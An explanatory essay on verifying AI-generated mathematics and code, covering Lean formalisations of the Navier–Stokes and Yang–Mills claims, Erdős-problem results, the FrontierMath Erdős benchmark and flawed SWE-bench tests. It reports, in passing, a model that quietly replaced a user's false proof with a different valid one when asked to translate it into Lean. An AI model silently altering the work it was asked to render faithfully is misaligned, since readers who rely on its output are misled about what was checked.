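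In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, leading mathematicians posed ten research problems whose solutions they already knew, and AI developers could submit full proofs. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it ran an unreleased model on all ten. After hearing from experts, it believed at least five of the proofs (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct, while several others were still under review. It had also thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

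OpenAI rated six proofs as probably right at some point, and at least one of them was wrong. This shows that a wrong proof from a model can look right to capable readers who have good reason to check it. It doesn't measure the error rate of journal referees, because the sample is tiny and the mistaken first judgement was OpenAI's own. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test was loosely controlled. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand passages that experts had queried, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts.

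Readers have an advantage over Lean because they judge the argument the author wrote, in the language in which other mathematicians will learn it. When a theorem has both a Lean proof and a prose proof, the Lean proof does not show that the prose proof is correct, though it is easy to assume that it does.

### Two proofs of Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Prize problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, so that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof on September 8, 2026 that this can happen. OpenAI published both a written paper and a Lean version.

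About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model took 88 hours to find the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Translating it into Lean with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison quotes OpenAI's figure of 130 billion output tokens for this problem alone. The agents relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, in which an infinite cascade of well-behaved flows adds up to one that breaks down.

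The result covers only part of what people usually mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. It establishes statements C and D of the official description, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports. The fluid in the proof begins at rest, so an outside force has to set it moving, which the official wording allows as long as the force is smooth. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the proof as eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". Even a perfect Lean translation of the official wording would not settle that dispute.

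Bastounis and colleagues asked whether the Lean proof and the written proof are the same proof. In at least two places they aren't. The first is Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which concerns an operation N that takes the derivative of a function in one fixed direction. Write N⁻¹F for the function you get by undoing this operation on F, and ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order *m*. The two versions are

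paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅,

where C and K don't depend on F. To keep *m* derivatives of the answer under control, the paper needs control of *m* + 4 derivatives of F, and the Lean code needs *m* + 5.

The difference comes from how the two arguments add up waves. Both break F into waves, and undoing the derivative can magnify a wave of frequency *k* by a factor of about *k*. The paper uses four extra derivatives to shrink each wave by a factor of *k*⁴, which leaves terms of size *k*⁻³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like a sum of *r*⁻², which is finite. The Lean proof uses terms of size *k*⁻⁴, which requires one more derivative.

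The second, larger mismatch concerns equation 10.19, near the end of the paper, which bounds a quantity involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean code proves a different bound, with an extra term for how sharply the velocity changes. Its proof uses a simpler fact, which is easy to prove, instead of a theorem that the paper cites.

Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra what they suspected about both passages, and it produced a detailed comparison for each in about three minutes, much faster than checking by hand. They expect more mismatches in the Navier–Stokes files and, based on a preliminary look, in the Lean version of a companion result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

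These differences arise because the model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and Lean cannot check whether the code follows the prose. Bastounis and colleagues show this with a school-level example. They gave ChatGPT a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, with a false proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who took the Lean file as a check on the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was valid.

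Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the Navier–Stokes theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes that the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The Lean proof reaches its conclusion with a weaker bound than the paper's, so the weaker bound isn't a flaw in that proof. The mismatch also doesn't suggest that the paper's stronger bound is false.

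According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That's plausible, but if so, Lean has checked only one of them. The 166-page paper that people are trying to learn from still needs referees like any other, and researchers would be mistaken to treat it as a verified account of the argument in the Lean files.

### How hard is it to translate faithfully?

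Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no AI system can always translate mathematics faithfully. They summarise their theorem by saying that the task is harder than any computational problem. Whether this weakens Lean as a check on AI depends on what the theorem covers.

Suppose a textbook numbers all polynomials with integer coefficients in ten variables, *n* and *x₁* to *x₉*. For polynomial number *e*, it defines *nₑ* as the smallest *n* for which the polynomial has no natural-number solution in the other nine variables. It sets *r* = 1/(*nₑ* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if *nₑ* exists. A faithful translator must therefore translate the remark if *nₑ* exists and refuse otherwise.

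No program can make that decision correctly for every *e*, even if it could look up whether any given program ever stops. That question is the halting problem, which no program can decide in general. Bastounis and colleagues then add more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition, which can make the decision harder without limit.

The proof relies on an infinite family of definitions designed to hide difficult questions. Mathematicians normally show that an object exists before they use it, so a referee would send the textbook back. The theorem rules out only a translator that always answers and is always right. It doesn't cover one that sometimes replies "I can't tell", or one that adds "if *nₑ* exists" to the statement and flags the change. It applies equally to a human translator who follows a fixed method. It doesn't establish how often a good translator would go wrong on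 a real paper.

In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. The project relied mostly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Lean users who read the results were scathing. The project reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but one reader, Jack McCarthy, couldn't find any without a fatal error.

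The length of a formalization matters less than how much of it people have to read. Bastounis and colleagues also mention Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines. Lean checks the proof, so people only need to read the statement to know that the theorem is true. That statement, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2, takes a line or two in Lean. A textbook translated into Lean has no single final statement, so readers have to compare every definition and theorem with the original.

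### 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts and claimed progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on its construction.

Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. It also reports that OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some results without Lean proofs might contain errors. OpenAI corrected several more papers after people found faults that invalidated the papers' conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to turn out to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some serious errors and is concerned about the majority that Lean hasn't checked.

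None of the withdrawn or corrected papers in these reports is identified as having a Lean proof of its main result. We would expect this if checking proofs in Lean prevents errors, but comparing error counts for papers with and without Lean proofs would be much better evidence. A wrong sign in the prose of a formalised paper would also be less serious, because the theorem could still hold even if the written argument failed, as with Navier–Stokes.

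The release also left out the problems that the model failed to solve. OpenAI has said there were thousands, and Sutherland argues that it should publish the list. If there were at least 2,000 failures, the model made progress on at most 16% of the problems it tried. The lower the success rate, the more false claims a reader should expect among the unchecked proofs, though the rate hardly matters for results that passed Lean with a faithful statement.

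### The withheld Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI announced three more results on October 26 and handled each differently. The first proved Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, about how waves behave, in every dimension. The conjecture's best-known consequence is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn a needle around. The second disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain computing problems can't be solved quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI released the model's work on both and asked the scientists who had proposed the hypothesis to help examine and explain the disproof.

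The third result was about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four known forces of nature. Solving the prize problem requires proving both that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object, with no approximations, and that it has a "mass gap", which means that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI said that its model had proved existence. According to the company's statement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, the model finished a written proof on September 9 and the Lean version on October 16. OpenAI didn't publish the 1,147 pages, but gave them to a committee of five physicists, who would decide what to do with them.

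On November 10, the committee declared itself satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean code, but still not the written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee's members "do not claim to fully understand" that proof. They had checked whether the Lean code matched the problem. If the code compiles and they are right about the match, the theorem is proved, even if they couldn't follow any of the argument.

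But Woit objects that the theorem isn't the one the prize requires. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description, which specifically excludes a weak kind of existence unless the solver also proves further properties, such as the mass gap. He says OpenAI proved existence only in this weak sense. Edward Witten, who helped write that description, called the proof a "very important milestone" and guessed that the mass gap is still far off. These views are compatible, because a theorem can be true, new and difficult without solving half of the prize problem, and checking the proof in Lean can't show whether it does.

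Later in November, after more criticism, the committee released the 1,147 pages. Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* notes that the committee's assessments mainly compare the Lean code with the written claims. The assessments of the other physics results were highly incomplete. OpenAI had said these results included a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. Woit argues that this is false, because the model's construction lacks a Higgs field, which is an essential part of the Standard Model. Whether a mathematical object deserves a name from physics is a question about physics, so Lean can't settle this either.

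Secrecy mattered less once the committee released the Lean code, because a published Lean proof lets outsiders confirm a theorem without the author's help. Until then, they had to rely on OpenAI's word. Within hours of the release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the code.

### What a proof checker can't judge

Lean checks a proof the same way whether the problem is a famous conjecture or a pointless exercise. This matters for the 372 problems on which OpenAI reported progress, because some of them may have interested nobody. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of the problems itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer a journalist's question about this suspicion.

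Lean also cannot check whether a proof explains anything. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that some mathematicians thought the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought it might help the field after "some serious re-writing".

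The Jacobian counterexample was just as mysterious on the day it appeared. Its determinant has 1,329 coefficients that must all vanish, while a general map of that degree has only 360 coefficients to adjust, according to the count in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026). Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone could have found the map by brute force. An explanation came within days. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a cubic with three different roots can be factorised like this in three ways, because any of the roots can supply the linear factor. Three inputs therefore give the same output, which explains the three points in the table. Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for one of the later steps.

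Gao used a geometric explanation of the counterexample, rather than the bare counterexample, to build the maps in higher dimensions. That makes the explanation a candidate for the kind of reusable idea that interpretability researchers want. It came from mathematicians who analyzed the map afterwards, some of them with AI help. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* cites Sanderson's remark that every AI-generated proof is at first an unsolved problem of exposition.

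Formalisation now takes far less labour than it used to. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a working week. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) describes the work as "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. At a page a week, OpenAI's 166-page paper would have taken one person more than three years, and research papers are much denser than textbooks. The company's agents took 17 hours. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, since they worked in parallel at considerable expense and didn't follow the paper faithfully. Even so, a lack of labour no longer explains why a major new theorem has no Lean proof.

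Missing definitions can still hold up formalization. Lean users share a large library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, and a theorem is much easier to state when the library already defines its terms. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* reports that a faithful statement of the Hodge conjecture needs several constructions that Mathlib doesn't contain, and describes supplying them as a substantial project. AI systems can write the missing definitions, but someone who understands the subject then has to read them.

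## Open mathematical problems as a comparison with experts

Checking a proof in Lean establishes that a theorem is true, but experts may have known the theorem already or never looked for it. If they tried to prove it and failed, that is better evidence that they didn't know it. AI companies therefore like to test their models on open problems. If mathematicians have wanted an answer for decades and a model supplies one, the model seems to know something they don't.

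That conclusion depends on the problem having really been open, able people having tried to solve it, the ideas in the solution not already being in print, and whoever reports the success also reporting the failures.

Much of the evidence comes from problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who often offered small cash prizes for solutions. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began collecting the problems on a website in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site lists 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. Some are central to whole subfields, while others never attracted much attention.

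### Was the problem really open?

In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Other people had already published these solutions. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* notes that "found" was technically true, because the model had located them by searching the literature.

A problem can stay on a list of open problems because the person who keeps the list hasn't seen the solution. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, then an undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported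 running Gemini on 700 conjectures marked open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

Finding a lost paper is useful, but it shows that people already had the knowledge. A model that writes out a proof without citing anything may also be repeating one from its training data. Barreto and Price's next result, on problem 728, has held up better, because nobody could find an earlier solution. A failed search doesn't rule one out, but it is stronger evidence when the problem is famous, since specialists would probably have noticed a solution.

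### Had able people tried?

Tao warns that the difficulty of Erdős problems varies by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones never received serious study. A problem that stayed open for fifty years may have had nobody working on it for most of that time.

The unit-distance problem is a much better test. The goal is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives almost 2*n*. Shrinking the grid so that neighbouring points are 1/5 apart gives more. Each point then has partners five steps away along its row or column, and also three steps along one axis and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Every point far from the edge has twelve partners, so there are nearly 6*n* pairs. Finer grids give each point still more partners, but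 the number grows very slowly.

In 1946, Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any ε > 0, the number of pairs would be below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of *n* points, with *n* as large as you like, that have at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs.

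The points of a square grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The new construction uses larger number systems of a similar kind. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the construction gives fewer unit distances as a quantity called the root discriminant rises. The construction therefore uses an infinite tower of number systems that grow ever larger while their root discriminants stay bounded. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build such towers.

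The improvement is small in practice. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin soon obtained an explicit exponent of 1.014114. At that rate, you need about 10²¹ times as many points to double the average number of partners. But Erdős had conjectured that no fixed gain in the exponent was possible, so even this small gain disproves his conjecture. The best upper bound is still *n*^(4/3), so the true growth rate remains unknown.

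Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them wrote a companion paper with a shorter version. One of the nine, Tim Gowers, said he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Several groups have since translated the argument into Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of 14,831 lines that takes two older theorems as given. Epoch AI mentions another of 1.2 million lines, most of which derive a deep result that the 18-page original cites.

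The result also led to others. The sum–product conjecture is, roughly, that either adding or multiplying all pairs from a set of numbers must give many different answers. Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of it for real numbers. The version for whole numbers is still open.

There is good evidence that experts had tried to solve the unit-distance problem. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it had been the subject of numerous papers and that Erdős had raised his prize from $300 to $500. However, most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so many were probably trying to prove it. Senger worked on lowering the upper bound, mostly between 2015 and 2021, before getting stuck. Decades of failure to prove a false statement are weak evidence of how hard it is to find a counterexample. Still, anyone could have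 looked for one, and the relevant number theory had been available for decades. The case for knowledge beyond experts is therefore strong, though slightly weaker than eighty years of failure suggests.

This kind of comparison will become harder to make. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them because AI has made it pointless. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Before long, most of the failed expert attempts at an open problem may have involved AI.

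### Were the ideas already in print?

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. One was a better upper bound on how tightly spheres can fit together in high-dimensional space. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* describes this as the first improvement to the general bound since 1978. Another was the first example of a non-sofic group. Groups are algebraic structures that can describe symmetries, and a sofic group is one that finite structures can approximate in a particular way. Mathematicians had wondered since 1999 whether every group is sofic.

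Each result came with a Lean proof, and the dispute that followed was about credit. OpenAI originally said in its announcement that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, experts objected that two of the most exciting results relied on recent work.

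The sphere-packing proof applies a Mellin transform, a standard way of rewriting a function, to the functions that give the bounds. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, says that OpenAI presented this as the first new idea in the proof, although it appears prominently in a 2016 paper he co-wrote. That paper was the top result when he searched the web for the relevant terms. He accused the company of plagiarism but was also "deeply impressed" by the theorem. The key step of the non-sofic construction combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, argued that those papers showed people were still making progress.

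OpenAI changed the wording about a decade without progress. It told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make "small updates" to the paper. Miller wrote on August 3 that the paper didn't cite his work, but *ThanksNOTgiving*, a later blog post hostile to OpenAI, says it cites the 2016 paper once, for a preliminary step. OpenAI may have added the citation when it updated the paper.

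The theorems are still new despite the missing citations. But if a central step was already in print, it shouldn't be credited to the model, and only what the model added is evidence of new knowledge. In the non-sofic case, the model added the combination of the two earlier papers. Specialists had both papers for seven years without combining them, which suggests that the combination wasn't obvious. They were also working on related problems, so they might have found it soon.

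Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, later asked whether his private ChatGPT sessions had contributed to the result. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen his unpublished work, and that no specific user data had been accessed. A literature search can't settle the question, because a model can learn from unpublished text.

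Comparing models from different companies can help show what a result depended on. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a claim that Anthropic's Claude Fable also proved the existence of non-sofic groups when asked. If it did so without help from OpenAI's announcement, the result didn't require access to Thom's chats. Levent Alpöge, who had used Fable to refute the Jacobian conjecture, reported using it to solve five of the ten problems in a day, with a generic prompt and no internet access. He thought only one of the five arguments was basically the same as Astra's.

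### Who counts the failures?

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the ten solutions at about $2,000. That figure covers only the problems the model solved. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success, but the announcement didn't list them, so readers can't tell whether the model solved ten problems out of twelve or ten out of a thousand.

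Success rates have been low where researchers have counted failures. In January 2026, a database of attempts on Erdős problems put the rate at 1–2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. In May, a DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353 at a few hundred dollars per problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) found that the nine formal statements came from seven problems, and that the system had unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. OpenAI had a model try about 4,000 problems for its October release of 722 manuscripts, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

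The second round of the First Proof challenge, in June 2026, used ten problems fixed in advance. Thirty referees graded the submissions without knowing who had written them, and seven problems received at least one passing solution. As in the first round, the mathematicians who set the problems already had solutions, so a correct answer can't show that a model knows something no expert does.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

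FrontierMath Erdős, which the research organisation Epoch AI launched on September 1, 2026, is a fixed list of 68 open conjectures. Bloom chose the ones he considered the most interesting and difficult on his site. He included a conjecture only if a person's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

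Adamczewski and Bloom gave every model one attempt at each conjecture. An attempt ended once the model had used $300 of computing or 72 hours. The model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. It could use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but not the internet. The checker, Comparator, rejected any submission that changed the statement, altered a definition or added an axiom.

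GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. This is weak evidence that Astra is better than the others. If two successes were distributed at random among five equally good models, both would go to the same model about one time in five.

Further attempts with Astra are more informative, though they varied in budget and set-up and don't count towards its score. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures, at a total cost of over $220,000.

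| Problem | What Astra showed | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums can be denser than Erdős thought | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | If every finite part of a network is close enough to two-colourable, three colours are enough for the whole | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from *n* numbers have at least about √*n* different prime factors between them | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
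| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth exponent for some problem about avoiding a fixed pattern in a network | 1 of 3 | $617 |

In Problem 1, which dates from 1931, Erdős considered sets of positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4 and 8 is one example, and 3, 5, 6 and 7 is another with a smaller largest number. He asked whether the largest of *n* such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known sets had shown that this fraction could be no higher than about 0.22. Astra proved that there is no such fraction, because for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

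Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Epoch keeps outside solutions separate from its own scores. The outside solutions show that AI could solve more of the problems, but they didn't have to meet the $300 limit.

### What a budget can separate

A simple program could list every possible Lean proof in order of length and check each one. Given unlimited time, it would prove any theorem that has a proof, without any knowledge of mathematics. With a budget of $300, it would make no progress on Bloom's problems. A model that succeeds within that limit must already have some information about where to look.

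Repeated attempts under a limit also help distinguish a dependable ability from a lucky find. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, once for $47, and problem 126 in all four. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the successful attempts produced three distinct arguments for each problem, which suggests that the model had enough knowledge to reach each answer in several ways. It solved problems 548 and 571 in one attempt out of three, so luck or further search may have mattered more there. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining problems.

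Even so, $300 can pay for a lot of search. The two solutions that counted took 15 and 16 hours, during which the model could test ideas with software, delegate work to copies of itself and correct its Lean code whenever the checker rejected it. The limit also applies only to the attempt. If the developer trained the model on millions of other proofs, the search for useful methods may have happened before the test began.

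A fixed sum also buys different amounts of search from different models, because their prices differ. Astra's prices weren't public, so Epoch used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half of Astra's. Astra's failed attempts therefore actually cost $545–572. Epoch later corrected for this by excluding the disproof of problem 1, which had cost $405. But Astra had planned its work around the wrong balance, and might have worked differently with the correct one.

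A model that fails within the budget may have found a correct argument but run out of money writing it in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on theorems missing from Lean's library. This test would be a poor fit for an 18-page proof that needs 1.2 million lines of code.

The biggest gap is in the data on human effort. Epoch recorded what Astra spent on problem 126, but nobody knows how many hours mathematicians have spent on it, or how many of them made a serious attempt. The expert baseline is their past work on the problem, which had no fixed budget and left few records of failed attempts. It would be fairer to pay a team of specialists to work on the same list for a year, though that wouldn't be practical for every benchmark. Without such a comparison, a success shows that the model did something experts hadn't done, but not how hard they had tried.

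### New concepts or skilled use of old ones?

Most of the mathematicians who have examined these proofs find that they use known ideas with great skill. Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas in the unit-distance proof to earlier mathematicians, "at least in retrospect". Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, still found the proof "really impressive" and called the construction intimidating. Thom described the non-sofic result as "creative and at the same time elementary". Astra also strengthened Henry Yuen's 2016 theorem about quantum games. Yuen said that the new proof started where his paper left off and got past the limits of his method with tricks that were probably known to people in other fields, but he couldn't yet see why anyone would have thought to try them.

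In August, Gowers observed that the most notable results from language models had tended to be examples or counterexamples (quoted in *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem*, 2026). Astra's five solutions to Bloom's problems, published two weeks later, weaken this pattern because three of them are proofs of general statements.

One of them is surprisingly short. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture is that every graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points, as long as *n* is at least *k*.

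To prove it, suppose that a graph has *n* points and *m* edges, and that some tree with *k* points is missing. For every possible order of the graph's points, the proof counts the points joined to the first one, then adds up these counts. Each point comes first in (*n* − 1)! orders, and each edge is counted once from each end, so the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. An argument that builds up the tree point by point shows that the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Dividing both by (*n* − 1)! gives 2*m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*, so a graph with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges must contain the tree.

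Counting over all orderings is an old technique, but experts had proved many special cases of the conjecture without finding this argument, so it is clearly something they lacked. It is harder to say whether the argument contains a new concept. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change in existing methods may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to distinguish a new idea from a repackaged one.

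People who explain a proof may also supply part of the concept. Astra disproved problem 1 by constructing a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which he found more natural. If other mathematicians use the lattice version, they will be learning an idea that came partly from Bloom.

The best candidate for a new concept may be the solution to problem 1196, which GPT-5.4 Pro found in about 80 minutes in spring 2026. The problem concerns sets such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. The model used Markov chains, random processes in which the next step depends only on the current state. Nature reports that this strategy surprised specialists. Tao said the solution revealed a previously undescribed connection between these processes and how whole numbers break into factors,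 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. He thought this would be a contribution "well beyond the solution of this particular Erdos problem". Both subjects are old, but a link between them could help mathematicians with other questions about whole numbers.

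## Code: what tests, measured performance and formal specifications certify

Code is one of the easiest things to check because anyone can run it. But each run shows only what the program does with one input, and people need programs to work on inputs nobody has tried. Programmers can test a sample of inputs, measure the program's performance, or prove that it meets a written specification. Most rely on tests, which give the weakest guarantee of the three.

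### What a thousand tests can miss

Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on 0.1% of its inputs, and a tester tries it on 1,000 inputs chosen at random. The program passes each test with probability 0.999, so it passes all of them with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The tester would need about 4,600 tests to bring that probability below 1%.

Passing tests is weaker evidence that a program is correct if it was chosen as the best of many. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). But if a model writes 10,000 such programs, each wrong on different inputs, there is a 35% chance that at least one passes. That is close to the 37% chance for a single program that is wrong on only 0.1% of inputs. Extra attempts raise the chance less if the programs all fail on the same inputs, because a test that catches one then catches the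 rest.

Random tests are also a poor way to find rare but important errors. If a calendar program mishandles only 29 February, it is wrong on one day in 1,461, and 1,000 random dates have about an even chance of missing the error. An experienced programmer would test that date on purpose, knowing that calendar programs often fail there. If a model writes a program that no expert understands, nobody knows which inputs are likely to cause errors.

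### Scores and specifications

In some tasks, the goal is to improve a number, such as running time, file size or how densely shapes are packed. Measuring it shows whether the model's result beats the best human one, without an expert having to judge. But a good score doesn't show that a program is correct. A sorting program that returned its input unchanged would run very fast without sorting anything. Beating a human record also means little if people put little work into setting it.

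A formal specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. A proof that a program meets its specification covers every input but, like a proof of a theorem in Lean, establishes only what is stated. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, a program too slow to be useful could satisfy the specification, because it has no time limit.

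When a new program has to produce the same output as an older one for every input, the older program can serve as the specification. This is useful for making existing software faster. It doesn't help when a model writes a program to do something no earlier program does, and most software has never had a complete specification.

### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each taken from a real problem in one of twelve open-source projects. AI companies have widely used it to compare models. The model is given a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to pass hidden tests. A person had already fixed every problem, so even a perfect score couldn't show that a model knows more than experts. But the benchmark is good evidence of how tests go wrong, because engineers have since examined its tests.

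OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each task. In February 2026, it audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, this time with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws.

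Most of these flaws cause the tests to reject correct work. In one task, the hidden tests require a function named get_annotation, but the description doesn't include that name. A model that fixes the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another task, the description covers only one of the three faults in mathematical software that the tests cover.

The 59.4% applies only to the hardest part of the benchmark. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the full set if all the others are sound. Epoch AI gave a lower estimate of 5–10%.

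OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

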